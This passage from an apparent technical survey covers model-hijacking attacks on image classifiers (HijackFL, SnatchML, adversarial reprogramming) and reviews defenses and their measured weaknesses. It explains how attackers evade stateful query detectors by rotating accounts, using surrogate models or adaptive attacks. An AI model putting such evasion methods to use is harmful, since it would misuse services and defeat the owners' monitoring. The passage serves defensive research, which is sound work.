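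SnatchML compares only a model's responses, not its inputs. Suppose a clinic deletes its recordings but keeps the class scores, believing they are anonymous. Someone who obtained the scores and could query the model with recordings of known people might be able to work out whose scores they are. An attacker who had the clinic's recordings could train a separate identification model instead, so the hijack is most useful to someone who sees only the responses. Ghorbel and colleagues did not test leaked scores as a separate case.

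A hijack can also get around restrictions on what a service may be used for. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* gives the example of spammers reprogramming an object classifier to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated sign-ups. This kind of misuse mostly concerns single-purpose models. Users can give a general image-and-text model any task by describing it, so no one needs to disguise digits as airplanes to have it read them. The owner of a general model has to decide which requests to refuse, whereas the owner of an animal classifier offers only to name animals and may not check for other uses.

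### Comparing the cloaked copies of a picture

Li and colleagues propose a defense that exploits the way HijackFL reads an answer. Of the nine cloaked copies of a digit, eight should have features close to those of the reserved class, and only one should not. The owner looks for this pattern in four steps:

1. Compute an anchor feature for every class, as the attacker does.
2. Extract the features of all the pictures in a set of queries.
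3. Measure the distance from each picture's features to each anchor.
4. Flag the set if exactly one picture is much further from some anchor than a threshold allows.

They report the attacker's remaining success instead of a detection rate. The table shows that success for ResNet-18, alongside the results for feature squeezing, the detector that simplifies each picture.

| Deployed task | Attacker's task | No defense | Comparing copies | Squeezing, strict | Squeezing, lenient |
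|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9 digits | 92.8% | 11.6% | 12.2% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 traffic signs | 75.5% | 11.6% | 12.7% | 71.3% |
| TinyImageNet-100 | 10 digits | 79.8% | 10.7% | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| TinyImageNet-100 | 10 traffic signs | 67.3% | 10.4% | 12.1% | 55.4% |

Comparing copies reduced the attack to guessing in every case, and did the same on MobileNet-V2. Strict squeezing was about as effective, but it severely hurt performance on the deployed task on both datasets. On TinyImageNet-100, accuracy fell from 55% to 24%. Lenient squeezing lowered accuracy there by five points and left most of the attack intact.

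The comparison of copies was unrealistically easy because the owner already knew which queries belonged together. Li and colleagues concede that an attacker can send the copies at different times, and that a real service would receive them mixed in with ordinary pictures. They also report no false alarms, on the grounds that the defense only applies to sets of cloaked pictures. In practice the owner would have to apply it to everyone's queries, and a customer who submits pictures of eight trucks and a horse might produce much the same pattern as a hijacker.

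An informed attacker could also make each cloak send the wrong digits to a different reserved class, so that the rejected copies no longer gather around one anchor. The attacker could still interpret the answers, because they always know which cloak a copy carries. Li and colleagues did not test this option.

Salem, Backes and Zhang found the same trade-off as with strict squeezing when they defended poisoned models. They passed every picture through an autoencoder trained on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, and this removed most of the disguised information. The attacker's accuracy on digits fell from 99% to 11%, but accuracy on the deployed task dropped by 37 points. They also considered rejecting pictures by the entropy of the model's output, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities. Ordinary and disguised pictures had overlapping entropy values, so a threshold would reject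 many legitimate queries.

### Watching an account's queries

An attacker who hijacks a model has to send many pictures with something in common. A stateful detector stores each account's earlier queries and looks for this similarity. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* adapts a detector that Chen and colleagues developed to detect classic adversarial examples.

A small network, the similarity encoder, turns every query into 256 numbers. The researchers trained it on pairs of ImageNet pictures to place pictures of the same class close together and pictures of different classes far apart. For each new query $x$, the detector finds the 50 closest earlier queries $x_1, \dots, x_{50}$ from the same account and computes their average distance:

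$$\bar d(x) = \frac{1}{50} \sum_{i=1}^{50} \|e(x) - e(x_i)\|_2$$

Here $e$ is the encoder. If $\bar d(x)$ is below a threshold, the detector flags the query and the owner blocks the account. A new account has an empty history, so an attacker can send at least 50 queries from each account before detection is possible.

The researchers tested attackers who started from scratch and attackers who first prepared a program on a surrogate model and then refined it with queries to the target. The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives detections as a share of the maximum, which is one for every 51 queries.

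| Attacker's task | Target model | Starting program | Accuracy | Queries | Detections | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | AlexNet | random | 77.5% | 110,400 | 1,810 | 83.6% |
| Retina | AlexNet | from surrogate | 80.0% | 14,400 | 208 | 73.7% |
| Retina | ResNet-50 | random | 76.6% | 110,400 | 1,794 | 82.9% |
| Retina | ResNet-50 | from surrogate | 77.6% | 14,400 | 193 | 68.4% |
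| Skin lesions | AlexNet | random | 79.4% | 43,680 | 805 | 94.0% |
| Skin lesions | AlexNet | from surrogate | 78.7% | 4,680 | 78 | 85.0% |

In these tests the detector raised an alarm every 54 to 75 queries on average. This forces the attacker to keep opening accounts but doesn't stop the attack. In the skin-lesion example, using a surrogate reduces the number of accounts the attacker needs from 805 to 78, with almost the same accuracy. Whether this deters attackers depends on how hard it is to open an account.

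The threshold allows false alarms on 0.1% of ordinary queries, a rate estimated by streaming ImageNet pictures in random order. A customer who sends 10,000 queries should therefore expect about ten false alarms, which is a problem if the owner blocks accounts after one. Real customers also send less varied pictures than a random stream. The encoder learned to place pictures of the same class close together, so a birdwatcher who submits only robins may trigger more false alarms than the test suggests.

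The researchers did not test an attacker who knows about the detector, and they assumed unlimited memory for old queries. Evidence from classic adversarial examples suggests that knowing about the detector helps an attacker a lot. According to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, ordinary attacks usually fail against recent stateful detectors even with 100,000 queries. One attack adapted to the detector needed about 1,500 queries on CIFAR-10, compared with 900 on an undefended model. In most settings the extra queries cost the attacker less than a dollar, and in the worst case about $18. This casts doubt on the remark in *From Head to Tail* that providers can easily spot large numbers of similar requests. But an adversarial program requires many more queries than a single altered picture, so hiding them may be harder.

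HijackFL sends no queries while it prepares its cloaks, so a stateful detector could catch it only once the attack is in use. Half of each pixel's value comes from one of nine fixed cloaks, and by the 51st digit the account has already sent each cloak 50 times. The encoder might detect this repetition, but no one has tested it.

A simpler sign is a lopsided distribution of answers, because if the cloaks work, the model assigns eight of every nine queries to the reserved class. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a related idea against model stealing, in which an attacker trains a copy of a model on its answers. Its detector checks whether an account's queries are distributed in the feature space like ordinary pictures of each class, and the defense gives suspicious accounts randomly altered predictions. The paper does not test this defense on hijacking. A hijacker could hide the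 pattern by adding ordinary pictures, but would then need even more queries.

None of this is likely to reveal SnatchML. A hijacker of an emotion classifier submits unaltered photographs of faces, as the owner expects every customer to do, so OOD detectors are unlikely to reject the photographs either.

### Making the model less informative

Ghorbel and colleagues try to defend against SnatchML by changing what the responses contain. They blame oversized networks for the problem, so their first defense is to use a narrower network. They trained each architecture at 14 widths, from a tenth to three quarters of the original, and chose the width that best balanced accuracy and size.

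Cutting a ResNet-9 that recognises emotions to a tenth of its width hardly changed its accuracy (93.7% before, 93.5% after). SnatchML's success at identifying 40 people fell from 23% to 14% using the class scores and from 48% to 36% using the features, but both results are still well above the 2.5% expected from guessing. Narrowing the network made no difference when the attacker used features to identify people from its training data, and compressing a pneumonia network made the type of infection slightly easier to infer.

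Meta-unlearning, their other defense, requires the owner to know the attacker's task in advance and to have labeled data for it. Training alternates between two steps. One lowers the loss $L_{dep}$ on the deployed task, and the other raises the loss $L_{att}$ on the attacker's task:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_{dep}(\theta), \qquad \theta_{new} = \theta' + \beta \nabla L_{att}(\theta')$$

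Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.01. In the paper, the second step starts from $\theta$ instead of $\theta'$, which would discard the first step. Since the networks did learn the deployed task, the researchers probably used the version above.

The table gives accuracy before and after adding meta-unlearning. SnatchML uses class scores here. The last column is for an attacker who has enough labeled data to train a network for the hijack instead of comparing distances.

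| Deployed task → attacker's task | Network | Deployed task | SnatchML | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion → identity | 2D-CNN | 94% → 67% | 29% → 33% | 84% → 12% |
| Emotion → identity | ResNet-9 | 95% → 62% | 21% → 27% | 41% → 11% |
| Emotion → identity | MobileNet | 93% → 77% | 24% → 23% | 65% → 50% |
| Gender → ethnicity | 2D-CNN | 87% → 65% | 29% → 27% | 51% → 15% |
| Gender → ethnicity | ResNet-9 | 88% → 76% | 28% → 32% | 44% → 16% |
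| Gender → ethnicity | MobileNet | 85% → 67% | 29% → 30% | 46% → 45% |
| Pneumonia → type of infection | 2D-CNN | 80% → 63% | 54% → 62% | 70% → 38% |
| Pneumonia → type of infection | ResNet-9 | 83% → 84% | 60% → 63% | 65% → 65% |
| Pneumonia → type of infection | MobileNet | 79% → 75% | 66% → 60% | 67% → 59% |

Meta-unlearning did not work against SnatchML, whose success rose in six of the nine cases. Meta-unlearning often helped against the trained attacker, but it lowered accuracy on the deployed task in eight cases, by up to 33 points, and an emotion classifier that is right 62% of the time may no longer be worth offering.

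There may be a limit to what any such training can achieve. The features of the small network that Ghorbel and colleagues describe as random could be used to identify people in the emotion dataset 67% of the time, although the network had not learned anything that training could remove.

None of these defenses has yet been independently tested against hijacking. Li and colleagues tested the comparison of copies only against attacks they had devised themselves, and Ghorbel and colleagues did the same with meta-unlearning and their compression method. The only evidence on using stateful detection against reprogramming comes from the paper that proposed it.

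### Returning only the top label

An owner can also limit what the server returns. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* reports that Google's service returned scores for only some of the top classes. The strictest limit is to return a single label without a probability. How much this helps depends on what the attacker reads from the model.

| Attack | What the attacker reads | Effect of returning only the top label |
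|---|---|---|
| HijackFL | Probabilities for every cloaked copy | Fewer usable answers |
| SnatchML | All class scores, or features | Large if the model has few classes |
| Adversarial program prepared by queries | Scores, to estimate gradients | Preparation becomes harder |
| Adversarial program prepared on a copy | Top label | None |
| Poisoned training data | Top label | None |

A HijackFL attacker who sees only labels can still read a digit if exactly one of the nine copies is classified outside the reserved class, but Li and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

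SnatchML can lose much of its accuracy when a service returns only labels. Suppose an emotion classifier has six labels and the attacker wants to identify 40 people who appear equally often. The attacker can match each label to only one person, so it is right at most $6/40 = 15\%$ of the time, even if the labels separate people as well as possible. An ImageNet model has 1,000 labels, so this limit doesn't apply, but SnatchML still loses accuracy on such a model when it sees only a few scores. Even when Ghorbel and colleagues' tests limited the attacker to a single score, the attacker could see that score's value, which a label-only service would also withhold.

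The measure does nothing against a poisoned model, including one hijacked through the distilled datasets of Shi and colleagues, because the label itself gives the answer. It also only slows down attackers who search by querying the model. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the top label and tests it on the image-labeling services of Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu. On Tencent's service, the attack's success rate was more than 44 percentage points higher than the strongest earlier method's, and it needed far fewer queries. However, this attack alters one picture at a time, and a program that has to work for thousands of pictures would be harder to find.

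Withholding probabilities also hurts honest customers. A clinic that sends uncertain scans to a doctor needs the probabilities to identify those scans. The owner could identify them on the server and return "uncertain" in place of a label, which would keep the scores private but give hijackers one more output to use.
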